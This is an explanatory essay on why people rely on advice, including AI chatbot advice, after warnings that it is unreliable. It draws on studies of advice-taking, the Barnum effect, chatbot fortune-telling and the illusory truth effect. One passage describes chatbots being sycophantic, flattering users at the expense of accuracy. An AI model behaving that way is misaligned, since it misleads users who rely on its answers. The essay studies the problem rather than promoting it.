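# Why people trust advice sources they are told are unreliable, and what this means for AI

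## Trust, reliance and what a warning should change

People often follow advice even after being told that its source is biased, frequently wrong or no better than chance. Psychologists have studied this for decades with human advisors, and more recently with AI systems such as chatbots, which usually carry a notice that their answers may contain errors. Here, an "advisor" is any source of advice, whether a person, a horoscope or a chatbot. A warning is any statement, made before or with the advice, that the advice may be wrong or biased. A disclaimer is a warning that appears in the same words beside every answer.

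In June 2025, for example, the lawyer Steven Feldman filed a brief for one of the defendants in a New York trademark lawsuit, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. According to the federal judge, Katherine Polk Failla, at least thirteen of the cases he cited did not exist, and eight others were real but did not contain the words he quoted. Two days after the filing, another defendant's lawyer sent him a list of the errors and raised the suspicion that they came from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The judge then ordered Feldman to explain himself. His reply also appeared to be AI-written, and it included a quotation that was not in the decision he cited for it. On 18 July the judge told him in writing that new technology did not excuse him from checking that his cases existed. Three weeks later he filed another brief that cited a non-existent case.

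Trust in the software explains little of this. *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) excerpts the ruling, in which the judge found that Feldman either knew or was aware of a high probability that his way of using AI would produce faulty citations. He had run his citations through AI programs instead of reading the cases, and he said he lacked time. He had also complained about the price of legal databases, though he admitted he had a way to use them. The judge had to infer his state of mind, and she did not believe everything he told her. Still, on her account, he relied on a source he had good reason to doubt, because checking it was inconvenient.

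### Trust, belief, reliance and compliance

Trust is the belief or feeling that an advisor's advice is likely to be right and well meant. Belief, in the narrower sense, is accepting one particular statement as true. Reliance is acting on advice or adopting its answer, whether or not one trusts the advisor. Mere compliance is reliance without belief, as when a person follows advice because of pressure, politeness or a wish to be finished. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, likewise treat trust as a psychological state and reliance as an action. They point out that the two do not always rise and fall together, because people also rely on a system to save time, lighten their work or find out what it can do.

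People can believe what someone says without trusting them. A car buyer may distrust a salesman on commission but still believe his claim that the older model burns more fuel, because the official figures are on the windscreen. People can also believe advice without relying on it, as when a smoker accepts all of a doctor's advice but keeps smoking.

People can trust one advisor much more than another without clearly acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human advisor by 0.92 of a standard deviation. Average donations were £25.8 after talking to the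 chatbot, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice, but differences of that size could easily have come from chance. Part of the reason may be that the chatbot and the human advisors recommended nearly the same amount when they suggested a sum, so following the more trusted advisor would not have led to a very different donation.

Compliance is harder to identify because it looks like trust from the outside. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a mock fire with 42 volunteers. A guide robot first led them to a room, in some cases after going to the wrong room and circling twice for no reason. For several volunteers, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Smoke then filled the hallway, and the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come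 in through. Paul Robinette, who ran the study, reported that all the volunteers followed the robot, however badly it had performed earlier.

The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure for people under time pressure. One of them, Alan Wagner, also thought that people credit such machines with more knowledge than they have. The first explanation is closer to compliance and the second to trust, and the experiment could not distinguish between them. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, which is some evidence that the pressure mattered.

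Reliance is misplaced when a person follows advice that is wrong, or follows it more closely than the advisor's accuracy warrants. Many papers call this overreliance. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. These definitions can conflict in a single case. Someone who knows nothing about a question and follows an advisor who is right 90% of the time has chosen sensibly, even if this particular answer is wrong. Researchers therefore need many answers, or a known accuracy rate, before they can call a person's reliance misplaced. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe underreliance, in which people ignore accurate recommendations and lose the benefit. They regard overreliance as typically unintentional, which probably fits the ordinary chatbot user better than Feldman.

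### How researchers measure reliance

Most research on advice uses a simple design called the judge-advisor system, which goes back to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. As *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* describes it, one person, the "judge", first estimates an unknown quantity. The judge then sees an independent estimate from another person, the "advisor", and gives a final answer. The difference between the judge's two answers shows how much the advice moved the judge.

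With numerical answers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose you first estimate 100, the advisor says 200, and you settle on 140. You moved 40 of the possible 100, so the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means you ignored the advice, and 1 means you adopted it. If you had moved away from the advice, to 80, the weight would have been −0.2. Negative weights are rare, perhaps under 5% of cases, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025).

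When the answers are choices instead of numbers, researchers count how often people switch. Jones, Wong and colleagues did this with chatbots in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). People who got no feedback on the right answers gave in to an always-wrong model 48% of the time. They had to judge the model's accuracy for themselves, so the result cannot show what people do after being told that an advisor is bad. Neither measure shows why people follow advice. A weight of 0.4 could mean that the person found the advice convincing or that they wanted to please the experimenter.

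In these experiments people mostly take too little advice. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* reports that an early review put the typical weight people give advice at 0.2 to 0.3, and a later meta-analysis, which pooled many experiments, put it at 0.39. If your errors and the advisor's are independent, centred on the truth and equally large on average, the best weight is 0.5, which halves the expected squared error. More generally, the best weight is your own error variance divided by the sum of both variances. An advisor whose typical error is twice yours should therefore get a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and one whose typical error is three times yours should get 0.1. Even a poor estimate usually deserves some weight, provided that the errors do not all lean one way.

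People may underuse advice because they can see their own reasons for an estimate but not the advisor's, so their own view seems better supported (Yaniv et al., 2012). *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends the habit. Participants would earn more in the laboratory if they took more advice, it argues, but they bring their habits from a world in which too much trust can do them serious harm. If people already give good advice too little weight, a warning that makes them discount all advice may leave them worse off.

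### When to follow a poor advisor

For a choice between two options, a short calculation gives the right response. Suppose you are 70% sure of A, and an advisor who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of yours, says B. This disagreement can arise because A is right and the advisor is wrong, which has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, or because B is right and so is the advisor, which has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The chance that A is right is then 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 37%, so you should switch to B. The same calculation for other advisors is below.

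| Advisor's accuracy | Your chance of being right with A, after the advisor says B | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 37% | B |
| 70% | 50% | either |
| 60% | 61% | A |
| 50% | 70% | A |
| 20% | 90% | A |
| 0% | 100% | A |

The rule is to switch only if the advisor's accuracy exceeds your confidence in your own answer. So a person who is 55% sure of A should switch to B if an advisor who is right 60% of the time says B, even though that advisor is often wrong. The lower rows of the table matter too, because people use "unreliable" for quite different advisors. One who is right half the time on two-way questions gives you no information, but if one who is always wrong says B, you should become certain of A.

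In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested people against the same rule. Their 545 American participants read transcripts of a 1950s television game in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one is telling the truth. Each participant picked a contestant in five transcripts, then saw an AI system's pick for each and could switch to it, with a $3 bonus at stake. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right in one, two or three of the five. About half the participants learned how many the AI got right.

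Among people with the worst AI, those who did not know its accuracy switched in 22% of transcripts, and those who had read that it was right in "one of the five sets" switched in 14%. By the rule, the second group should never have switched, because with three contestants people must give their own favourite at least a one-in-three chance, and the AI was right only one time in five. But 14% averages less than one switch per person, and some people may have been trying to pick out the AI's single correct guess. The disclosure also eliminated the harm from switching, which cut accuracy by five percentage points among participants who had not seen it.

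Participants made the opposite error with the best AI, relying on it too little. They already expected an AI to be right about 60% of the time, so learning that this was its actual accuracy changed almost nothing. Informed participants scored 46%, but would have scored 60% if they had always copied the AI. They felt about 60% sure of their own picks, which were right about 37% of the time. People who overestimate their own accuracy will still turn down good advice, even if they apply the switching rule faithfully.

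Another assumption is that people and the AI make errors independently, which looks doubtful here. On the transcripts where the AI did worst, people also did worst, with only 28% of their own picks correct. When the same hard questions mislead both, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if their errors were independent.

### What different warnings should change

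The most common warning is that errors are possible. This is true of every advisor, so how much the warning should change someone's reliance depends on what they already believed. Someone who thought a chatbot was infallible should start checking its answers, at least where a mistake would have serious consequences, but someone who already assumed it was right nine times in ten learns nothing from the warning. A vague warning about a good source may therefore rightly change very little, and if a study finds that a disclaimer doesn't change reliance, that alone doesn't show that anyone made a mistake.

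An error rate is more useful than a general warning because people can compare it with their own confidence. But it is an average, so a system that is right 80% of the time overall may be nearly perfect on easy questions and close to guessing on hard ones, which are the ones people tend to want advice on.

A conflict of interest should make people discount advice that serves the adviser's interest more than advice that goes against it. Suppose again that you are 70% sure A is better, and that a salesman earns a commission on B. He recommends B whenever B is better, and also in eight out of ten cases when A is better. If he recommends B, your confidence in A should fall only from 70% to about 65%. If he recommends A, you can be certain that A is better. In practice, a buyer who learns of the commission seldom learns how often it changes the recommendation, and has to guess.

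If the outcome is random, as with a fair coin, no forecast deserves any weight, even if many earlier ones came true. But following a forecast does not reduce anyone's chance of being right, so the mistake of trusting it is visible only when someone pays for the prediction or bets more because of it.

People may rely on an advisor more than a warning justifies for several reasons, which call for different remedies. They may not notice the warning, in which case they will be unable to recall it afterwards. They may notice it but apply it too weakly, lowering their estimate of the advisor's accuracy but not as far as the stated figure. Other cues, such as fluent wording or an expert manner, may outweigh the warning, in which case it should work better when the same advice is worded more plainly. Or people may believe the warning fully but follow the advice anyway because they are short of time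 or do not want to offend. A clearer warning would do little for them, but more time or a chance to decide in private might do more.

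## Vague personal statements that people accept as accurate

People might trust a source despite a warning if it seems to describe them accurately. Horoscopes, palm readings and some personality tests contain statements that would fit almost anyone, yet people tend to rate them as accurate descriptions of themselves in particular. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. In most experiments on it, experimenters gave people worthless feedback and presented it as genuine. Such experiments can show how an advisor with nothing to offer wins trust, but not whether people would still trust that advisor after a warning.

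### A demonstration in a psychology class

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes an experiment in Forer's introductory psychology class. He told the students about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a test covering hobbies, reading, job duties and secret ambitions, and they asked to take it and have their personalities evaluated. He gave it to 39 of them and promised each a short personality sketch after he had examined their answers. A week later each student received a typed sketch with his or her name on it. The sketches were identical, and most of their 13 statements came from an astrology book sold at a newsstand. To keep students from reading each other's copies, Forer used a quiz set for the same day as an excuse to seat them two places apart.

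One statement was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Others described the reader as having unused abilities, or as sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the test revealed personality and how well the sketch captured their basic characteristics. Then they marked each statement as true, false or uncertain. Thirty-four of the 39 gave the sketch a 4 or a 5, and the average works out at 4.26. On average they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements. All but one agreed that they were self-critical, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were "pretty unrealistic".

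Students who accepted more of the statements tended to rate the sketch higher, so they were paying some attention to its content. Their ratings of the test showed no such relation, but 38 of the 39 students rated the test 4 or 5, so a weak relation would have been hard to detect. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4.

Forer then asked who thought the test had done a good job, and nearly every hand went up. He read out the first statement and asked who had something similar. This time every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing. At least a third of the students asked for copies so they could try the trick on their friends. Three weeks later he asked the 32 students present to write down their ratings from memory. Of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5, eight remembered a lower rating, and nobody remembered a higher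 one than they had given. He thought they were protecting their self-esteem, though they may have inferred their ratings from what they now thought of the sketch.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

The name "Barnum effect" began as a criticism of psychologists, not their clients. In *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, Meehl (1956) wanted a name for clinical procedures that seem to succeed only because their descriptions are trivial, such as a report that a psychiatric patient has some trouble relating emotionally to others. He borrowed the name from his colleague Donald Paterson, who used an all-purpose personality sketch of his own in talks to luncheon clubs and spoke of "personality description after the manner of P. T. Barnum", the circus owner.

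His argument concerned base rates, the share of a population that has a given trait. Suppose a test detects 80% of the people with a trait and wrongly flags 15% of those without it. If 90% of a clinic's patients have the trait, a psychologist who follows the test will classify 80.5% of them correctly. A psychologist who ignores the test and says every patient has the trait will be correct for 90%. A high rate of correct descriptions therefore doesn't show that the test works.

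Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, a review of the research, object to calling people gullible for accepting vague personal statements, because many of the statements are true of them. A self-critical person is right to agree with a description that calls them self-critical. Readers go wrong when they then treat the description's accuracy as evidence that its source has insight.

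Suppose that a statement fits 90% of people, and that a source with real insight would produce statements that fit 95% of the time. You begin 10% confident that a particular source has such insight, and its first statement fits you. Your confidence should rise to

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.905

or about 10.5%. A worthless source would have scored the same hit nine times in ten, so the hit tells you almost nothing about which kind of source you have.

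Further hits add little. Even if all 13 statements in a sketch fitted you, and each counted as a separate test, your confidence would rise only from 10% to about 18%. A miss matters much more, because the insightful source misses 5% of the time and the worthless one 10%. Each miss therefore halves the odds that the source has insight, and it takes about 13 hits to offset it. Ten hits and three misses, roughly the average score in Forer's class, would lower your confidence from 10% to about 2%. These figures are only an illustration, since several of Forer's statements fitted far fewer than 90% of the students.

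A specific statement can be much better evidence that a source is insightful. If a statement would fit only one person in twenty, and an insightful source would get it right half the time, then one correct statement should raise your confidence that the source is insightful from 10% to 53%. To distinguish a specific statement from a vague one, a reader needs to know how many other people it would fit, and a private reading doesn't include that information. Forer's students learned it only when they saw everyone else raise their hands.

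People can sometimes recognise that a personality sketch would fit many others. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1977 study by Greene in which students rated a general sketch as accurate but, when asked directly, said that it did not describe them as unique individuals and would fit their classmates as well. In other experiments, people rated "their" sketch as truer of themselves than of people in general. Dickson and Kelly suspect that people separate accuracy from uniqueness mainly when a question prompts them to. If so, asking "how many others would this fit?" might help, although people who recognise that a sketch is general won't necessarily think less of the test behind it.

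### What makes people accept a description

Fairly solid evidence shows that people are more likely to accept a general description as accurate when they are told it is specifically for them. In 1972, Snyder and Larson gave people a general sketch, telling some that it was specifically for them and others that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as more accurate. Dickson and Kelly count several replications, as well as two experiments in which the difference was mostly in the same direction but too small to be statistically reliable.

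Similar evidence shows that people accept flattering sketches more readily than unflattering ones, but the reason is harder to identify. All but one of the experiments that the review covers found this preference. The exception, by Dmitruk and colleagues in 1973, relied on judges' ratings of what participants said, and two later experiments that asked participants directly did find the preference. However, making a statement more favourable usually also changes how many people it fits. For example, more people are well liked than widely disliked, so people may accept the kinder statement because it is true of them.

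Differences between people suggest that flattery itself might make people more likely to accept a sketch. Mosher (1965) found that people with a strong need for social approval were more likely than others to accept favourable sketches and less likely to accept unfavourable ones, with correlations of about 0.3. But these people may also have thought more highly of themselves to begin with, in which case the favourable sketches matched what they already believed.

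The status of the person giving the feedback seems to matter little. Ulrich and colleagues had students test their friends, who rated the sketch they received at 4.05 on average. People in an earlier experiment had rated a sketch from a psychologist at 4.38. Snyder and Larson found identical averages, 4.6, for a graduate student and a clinical psychologist. Dickson and Kelly also cite Orpen and Jamotte as finding no significant difference, but the averages they give are 3.48 for a psychologist, 3.48 for a computer and 2.37 for a fellow student. With 29 people in each group, a gap that large should normally be statistically significant, so the 2.37 may be a misprint.

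According to the review, unfavourable feedback is an exception, and people accept it more readily from a high-status source. This exception seems less certain, because a 1984 study by Baillargeon and Danis found that people accepted unfavourable feedback no more readily on a computer printout than in handwriting. They had expected the printout to be accepted more readily because a computer had more prestige.

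### Whether disbelief protects people

A few of these early experiments come close to testing a warning. In 1967, Lattal and Lattal gave people a personality sketch that supposedly came from a drawing test. They told some people the test was valid and others that it was invalid. The average rating was 4.29 in the "valid" group and 3.55 in the "invalid" group. Dickson and Kelly report that the difference was not significant, but the groups had only 24 and 27 people, and the estimated drop was about three-quarters of a point. The experimenters did not check whether people believed what they were told about the test. In 1977, Collins and colleagues found a smaller gap, with average ratings of 4.06 for a test presented as valid and 3.84 for a satirical one, in groups of 16 and 13 people.

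These results are too imprecise to prove that people ignore a source's bad reputation. Even with more precise results, a high rating would be hard to call a mistake, because someone who knows that a test is a joke can still truthfully report that its description fits.

Researchers can also study this question by testing people who already disbelieve in a source. Astrology suits this purpose because psychologists have found that it has no predictive validity, as Edwards, March and colleagues (2025) note in *Intelligence and Individual Differences in Astrological Belief*. In *Belief in Astrology*, French, Fowler and colleagues (1991) asked 52 people, mostly sixth-form students, how strongly they believed in astrology. Each person then read three printouts, supposedly from rival horoscope programs. One was based on the person's own date of birth, one was another participant's horoscope, and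 the third was Forer's old sketch without its statement about sex. The participants rated the accuracy of each printout from 1 to 5.

| Belief in astrology | People | General sketch | Another person's horoscope | Own horoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 7 | 4.14 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Moderate | 31 | 3.77 | 3.00 | 3.16 |
| None | 14 | 3.29 | 3.07 | 2.79 |

Every group preferred the general sketch, and no group could tell their own horoscopes from other people's. Belief made no statistically significant difference, but with only seven strong believers and 14 disbelievers, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Disbelievers rated the general sketch 0.85 of a point lower on average than strong believers did, so disbelief may give some protection against accepting vague descriptions.

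French and colleagues also asked whether each printout was evidence for astrology, which is closer to the actual error. Twenty of the 52 people thought the general sketch was evidence, while 11 thought their own horoscope was. The researchers did not report how many of the twenty were disbelievers. They also asked how personal each printout seemed, but the averages they published cannot be right, because the average for the whole sample is lower than the average for every group within it.

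A personality sketch that seems to fit may improve doubters' opinion of personality tests. Dickson and Kelly describe an experiment by Hinrichsen and Bradley in which people rated how accurately such tests describe people, both before and after receiving a general sketch. Those who began with a low opinion of the tests still rated them lower than the others did afterward, but both groups' ratings rose.

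### Invented predictions credited to AI

*Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) used a similar deception in an early experiment with AI. The 238 participants completed sham astrology and personality assessments and played a simulated investment game. They then read predictions about their future investing, which the researchers had invented but attributed to AI, astrology or personality psychology. Half received positive predictions and half negative ones. All participants rated the predictions on a seven-point scale for validity, reliability, usefulness and how personal they seemed.

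In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated validity rating was 5.10 for the reference case, a woman with a bachelor's degree who received a positive prediction from the supposed AI. Predictions credited to astrology scored 0.66 points lower, while those credited to personality psychology scored about the same as the AI's. Ratings of the AI predictions also varied by measure. Compared with validity, they were 0.23 points higher for how personal the predictions were and 0.91 points lower for reliability.

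Participants rated negative predictions 1.19 points less valid than positive ones, and the difference was similar for all three sources. This resembles the older finding about favourable content and is ambiguous in the same way. People may have rated the positive predictions higher because they liked the good news, or because it matched how they expected to invest.

People who scored higher on analytic thinking did not rate the AI predictions measurably lower. The researchers measured analytic thinking by combining a short test of problems with tempting wrong answers and a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking hard. Each extra point on the combined scale was associated with a validity rating 0.13 higher for the AI predictions, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.26. The estimated relation with reliability and usefulness ratings was close to zero. Because people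 in this study had little to check the predictions against, the result does not rule out a benefit in other settings, particularly where careful thought could expose an error.

People who believed the astrology predictions also tended to believe the AI ones, as did people with stronger paranormal beliefs. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a kind of superstition about AI. But some people may give high ratings to whatever they read. Because the same participants rated all three sources in one session, this habit would make the scores correlate even if people thought about AI and astrology quite differently.

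The experiment tested whether people accept bogus feedback. It did not test how they respond to a warning, because nobody told the participants that the AI was unreliable. It also did not test whether people rely on the feedback, because it measured their ratings and not what they did with their money. Without genuine predictions for comparison, it cannot show how much of the acceptance came from vagueness.

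### Fortune-telling with chatbots

Many people in China ask chatbots to tell their fortunes. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,045 posts on the social media platforms RedNote and Weibo and interviewed 20 users for *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*. People most often asked about romance (27% of posts) and careers (23%), and a few hoped to find lost property. Many gave the chatbot their date and time of birth and told it to act as a master of a traditional system such as Bazi, which reads a person's fate from the moment of birth.

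About 61% of the posts were positive about the practice and 6% were negative, but these figures are poor evidence of how many users believe in it. The positive posts included jokes about chatbots replacing human fortune-tellers, and the RedNote posts came from the top search results, where striking successes are more likely to appear than dull failures. Many users knew the practice had limits. Among posts that discussed fortune-telling in general, 45% raised concerns about reliability or safety, including the worry that AI tells people what they want to hear.

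Interviewees described the chatbot as more useful for emotional support than for accurate predictions. They said its readings rarely changed their beliefs or decisions, although some reported a shift in outlook or small changes in behavior. On this account, they used the advice without believing it. A warning that the predictions are worthless would then change little, because users already think so and want something else from them.

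In *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found more signs of belief. They collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments from RedNote (Xiaohongshu) and interviewed 32 users and professional diviners. Among commenters who took a clear position, more thought the readings worked than thought they did not. Believers often defended a reading by saying that it fitted their life story or that later events had confirmed it, the same weak evidence that impressed Forer's students.

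Some users also repeated a question or asked a second chatbot to see whether the answers agreed, which someone who wanted only comfort would have little reason to do. However, agreement is very weak evidence of accuracy, because two chatbots trained on the same divination books can give the same fortune even if neither can predict the future.

Li and colleagues also cite Hong and Henrich's argument that divination comforts people or settles disputes only because they find it at least somewhat informative. If that is right, seeking comfort and believing the reading are not really alternatives. A person might reject the prediction when asked but still feel better because it was good news, or feel drawn to an answer they know is baseless.

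The interviews probably give better evidence about decisions than the comments do, because someone can praise a reading without acting on it. But many Chinese people regard the practice as superstition, so interviewees may play down its influence on them out of embarrassment. A researcher could learn more by inviting users to bet small sums on specific predictions. Users who wanted only reassurance would probably decline, or bet no more than they would on a random prediction.

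### Chatbots with a record of their users

A newspaper horoscope is the same for everyone with the same birth sign, whereas a chatbot may have months of a user's conversations to draw on and can produce statements that fit very few other people. An accurate statement of this kind is good evidence of insight only if the user had not already given the chatbot the information behind it. Suppose a woman mentions in March that she has left her job, and in May the chatbot describes her as someone who has recently given up security for freedom. A chatbot that stored her earlier message would be equally likely to produce this description whether or not it could work out anything new about her, so the description should not raise her confidence in its insight.

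Such a chatbot may also be sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It could then interpret accurate personal details in a flattering way, and the accurate details might make the interpretation more believable.

Asking people how accurate a description seems will not reveal whether it is really personal. Poškus (2014), in *A New Way of Looking at the Barnum Effect*, gave students a 240-item personality questionnaire and then gave 243 of them one of four kinds of profile: their true results, results reversed to be as wrong as possible, a flattering profile, or one that described them as average in every respect. The median rating was 6 out of 7 for the true, flattering and average profiles, and 5 for the reversed one. Students who were close to average would have found the reversed profile only mildly wrong, which may explain part of its score.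 In the flattering group, ratings of individual statements correlated with students' actual results on four of the five traits, so these ratings seem to be a better guide than an overall rating.

A better experiment would vary the content and the label separately. Researchers would ask regular chatbot users for access to their past conversations and have the chatbot write a profile of each person. Half would then receive their own profile, and half would receive an about equally flattering profile of another user of similar age and background. Within each half, the researchers would tell some people that the profile came from their own conversations and others that it described people in general. If the personal label raised ratings even when people received another user's profile, they would be responding to apparent personalisation. If people rated their own profiles higher whichever label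 they saw, the content would matter.

To find out whether that difference amounted to insight, the researchers would have to remove every statement that repeated what the user had typed. They could compare the remaining statements with information the chatbot never had, such as a close friend's description or the user's choices over the following month. They could also have participants answer unrelated estimation questions with the chatbot's help before and after reading the profile. A rise in the weight of advice would show that a good description makes people rely more on the same chatbot for unrelated questions. The researchers could test whether a warning prevents that rise by first telling some participants that the chatbot's profiles were no more accurate than a stranger's guess.

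## Easy wording and ready answers

People accept vague descriptions that seem to fit them. They can also accept a statement on any subject because it is easy to read, hear or understand. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Schwarz (2020) distinguishes ease of perceiving words, which depends on such things as how long they stay on a screen, from ease of understanding what they mean. Chatbot answers are usually easy to perceive and to understand, since they come as clean text in orderly sentences. They also come within seconds and on almost any subject, so people may follow them simply because they are available, regardless of how they are worded.

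### How ease can pass for truth

In the usual explanation, clear print, simple words or having seen a statement before makes it easier to process, and readers notice the ease but not its cause. If they must judge whether the statement is true and have no firm knowledge to go on, the ease feels like a sign that it fits with what they already know, so they lean towards "true". Readers who realised that the ease came from the print would have no reason to do this.

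Statements that are easy to process are often somewhat more likely to be true, because people meet a true statement like "Paris is in France" far more often than any one false claim about where Paris is. Unkelbach's *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) reports three experiments suggesting that people learn this link from experience. After a training phase in which the easier statements tended to be false, people judged easy statements less true. Even when the training used text colour to make statements easier or harder to read, the effect carried over to statements that were easy because people had seen them before. So in principle people could learn to distrust polished answers from a chatbot, but only if they found out which ones were wrong.

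In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied only how easy statements were to read. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half naming well-known cities and half naming obscure ones. Blue and red text was easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue text was harder. As Reber and Schwarz expected, students called the easy-to-read statements true more often. They called the harder ones true about as often as if they were guessing.

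The effect was small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation. With a gap that size, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* notes that several studies have found the same pattern with colour contrast. It also describes a theory that ease of reading makes a statement seem truer mainly when the ease is surprising, after a run of text that was hard to read. If so, a chatbot whose answers are all equally clear should gain less from clarity than these experiments suggest.

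A related claim has weaker support. In 2007 Alter and colleagues reported that people made fewer mistakes on trick reasoning problems in a hard-to-read font, supposedly because the difficulty made them think harder. But when Meyer and colleagues pooled 17 studies in 2015, the font made no difference. Making a chatbot's answers harder to read is therefore unlikely to get people to check them.

### Repeated statements

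Repetition increases belief in a statement more than legible print does. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements and later rate the truth of a mix of old and new ones. They tend to rate the old ones as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues estimated this effect at 0.49 standard deviations, almost four times the effect of legibility in Reber and Schwarz's experiment.

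Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repetition made people rate false statements as truer even when a later quiz showed they knew the right answer. Many psychologists had assumed that repetition worked only on statements people knew nothing about. The higher ratings do not mean that people came to believe the statements, since someone can rate a repeated falsehood as truer than a new one but still think it probably false.

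Fazio and colleagues also compared two accounts of how people reach such judgments. In one, people search their memory first and go by ease only if they find nothing. In the other, they sometimes answer from ease straight away and never get as far as their memory. Suppose someone knows 80% of the relevant facts, answers from ease 20% of the time when it is available, and otherwise guesses "true" half the time. If memory comes first, this person will call a repeated falsehood true with probability

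0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.12

and if ease comes first, with probability

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.28

With these invented numbers, someone who knew every fact would still make mistakes 20% of the time if they relied on ease first, but would make none if they relied on memory first. The ease-first account fitted the participants' answers better.

Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) tested something closer to an advisor that people know is unreliable. Participants heard statements in different voices and learned that some voices gave true statements and others gave false ones. They still rated statements from the "false" voices as truer than statements they had never heard, unless the voices were especially memorable. Anyone who remembered that a statement came from a "false" voice should have rated it lower than a new one, because the label was strong evidence against it.

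The researchers concluded that memory of the source and familiarity influenced people separately. People could deliberately use what they remembered about the source, but the statement also felt familiar whether they wanted it to or not. When the researchers made it harder to use that memory deliberately, people relied on the source less, but familiarity influenced them as much as before. On this account, a warning about a source protects people only while they remember which statements came from it. Someone who acts on a chatbot's answer at once can still see the disclaimer, but a week later the claim may feel familiar after they have forgotten the disclaimer and even that the claim came from a chatbot.

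Warnings given beforehand remove some of the repetition effect, but how much depends on the warning. In 2017 Nadarevic and Aßfalg explained the effect to some participants and asked them to avoid it. This produced no statistically reliable reduction in their first experiment. In their second, they added reminders and questions to check understanding, and the effect shrank but did not disappear. Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz (2020) instead told people before the first reading that half of the statements were false. Those people later showed a smaller repetition effect than people who weren't warned, though repetition still raised their ratings.

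So the warnings that worked were ones people had understood, or ones that gave an error rate before people read the statements. A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives no error rate, and nobody checks whether users have understood it.

### Longer answers

A chatbot can also make an answer more persuasive by lengthening it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to quiz questions, with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although those answers were no more accurate. (The researchers also varied how certain the wording sounded.)

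Ease of reading does not explain this very well, because a long explanation takes more work to read than a short one. People may instead treat length as a sign of knowledge. That often makes sense with human advisors, since someone who is bluffing tends to run out of things to say. But a language model can write three paragraphs supporting a wrong answer as easily as one. Detail may also make a claim easier to picture, which would be ease of understanding rather than ease of perception.

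### When the answer could have been "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people who do not know an answer still decline to give one when an AI has one ready. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would tend to invent an answer.

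In the first experiment, people in the AI group could put each question to a live model, Step 3.5 Flash, which failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. The later experiments used 18 stored answers from the same model, three per question. Only two of the 18 would have counted as acceptable. In the last experiment the AI's answer appeared automatically, whereas in the others people had to ask for it. Some participants in the last three experiments also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer.

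| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

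When no money was at stake, participants had nothing to lose by guessing, so the fall in "I don't know" answers is not in itself a mistake. The loss of correct answers is more worrying. Copying every stored answer would have scored about 11% at best, and the AI groups did no better than that without money at stake, so many participants must have dropped answers they would otherwise have got right.

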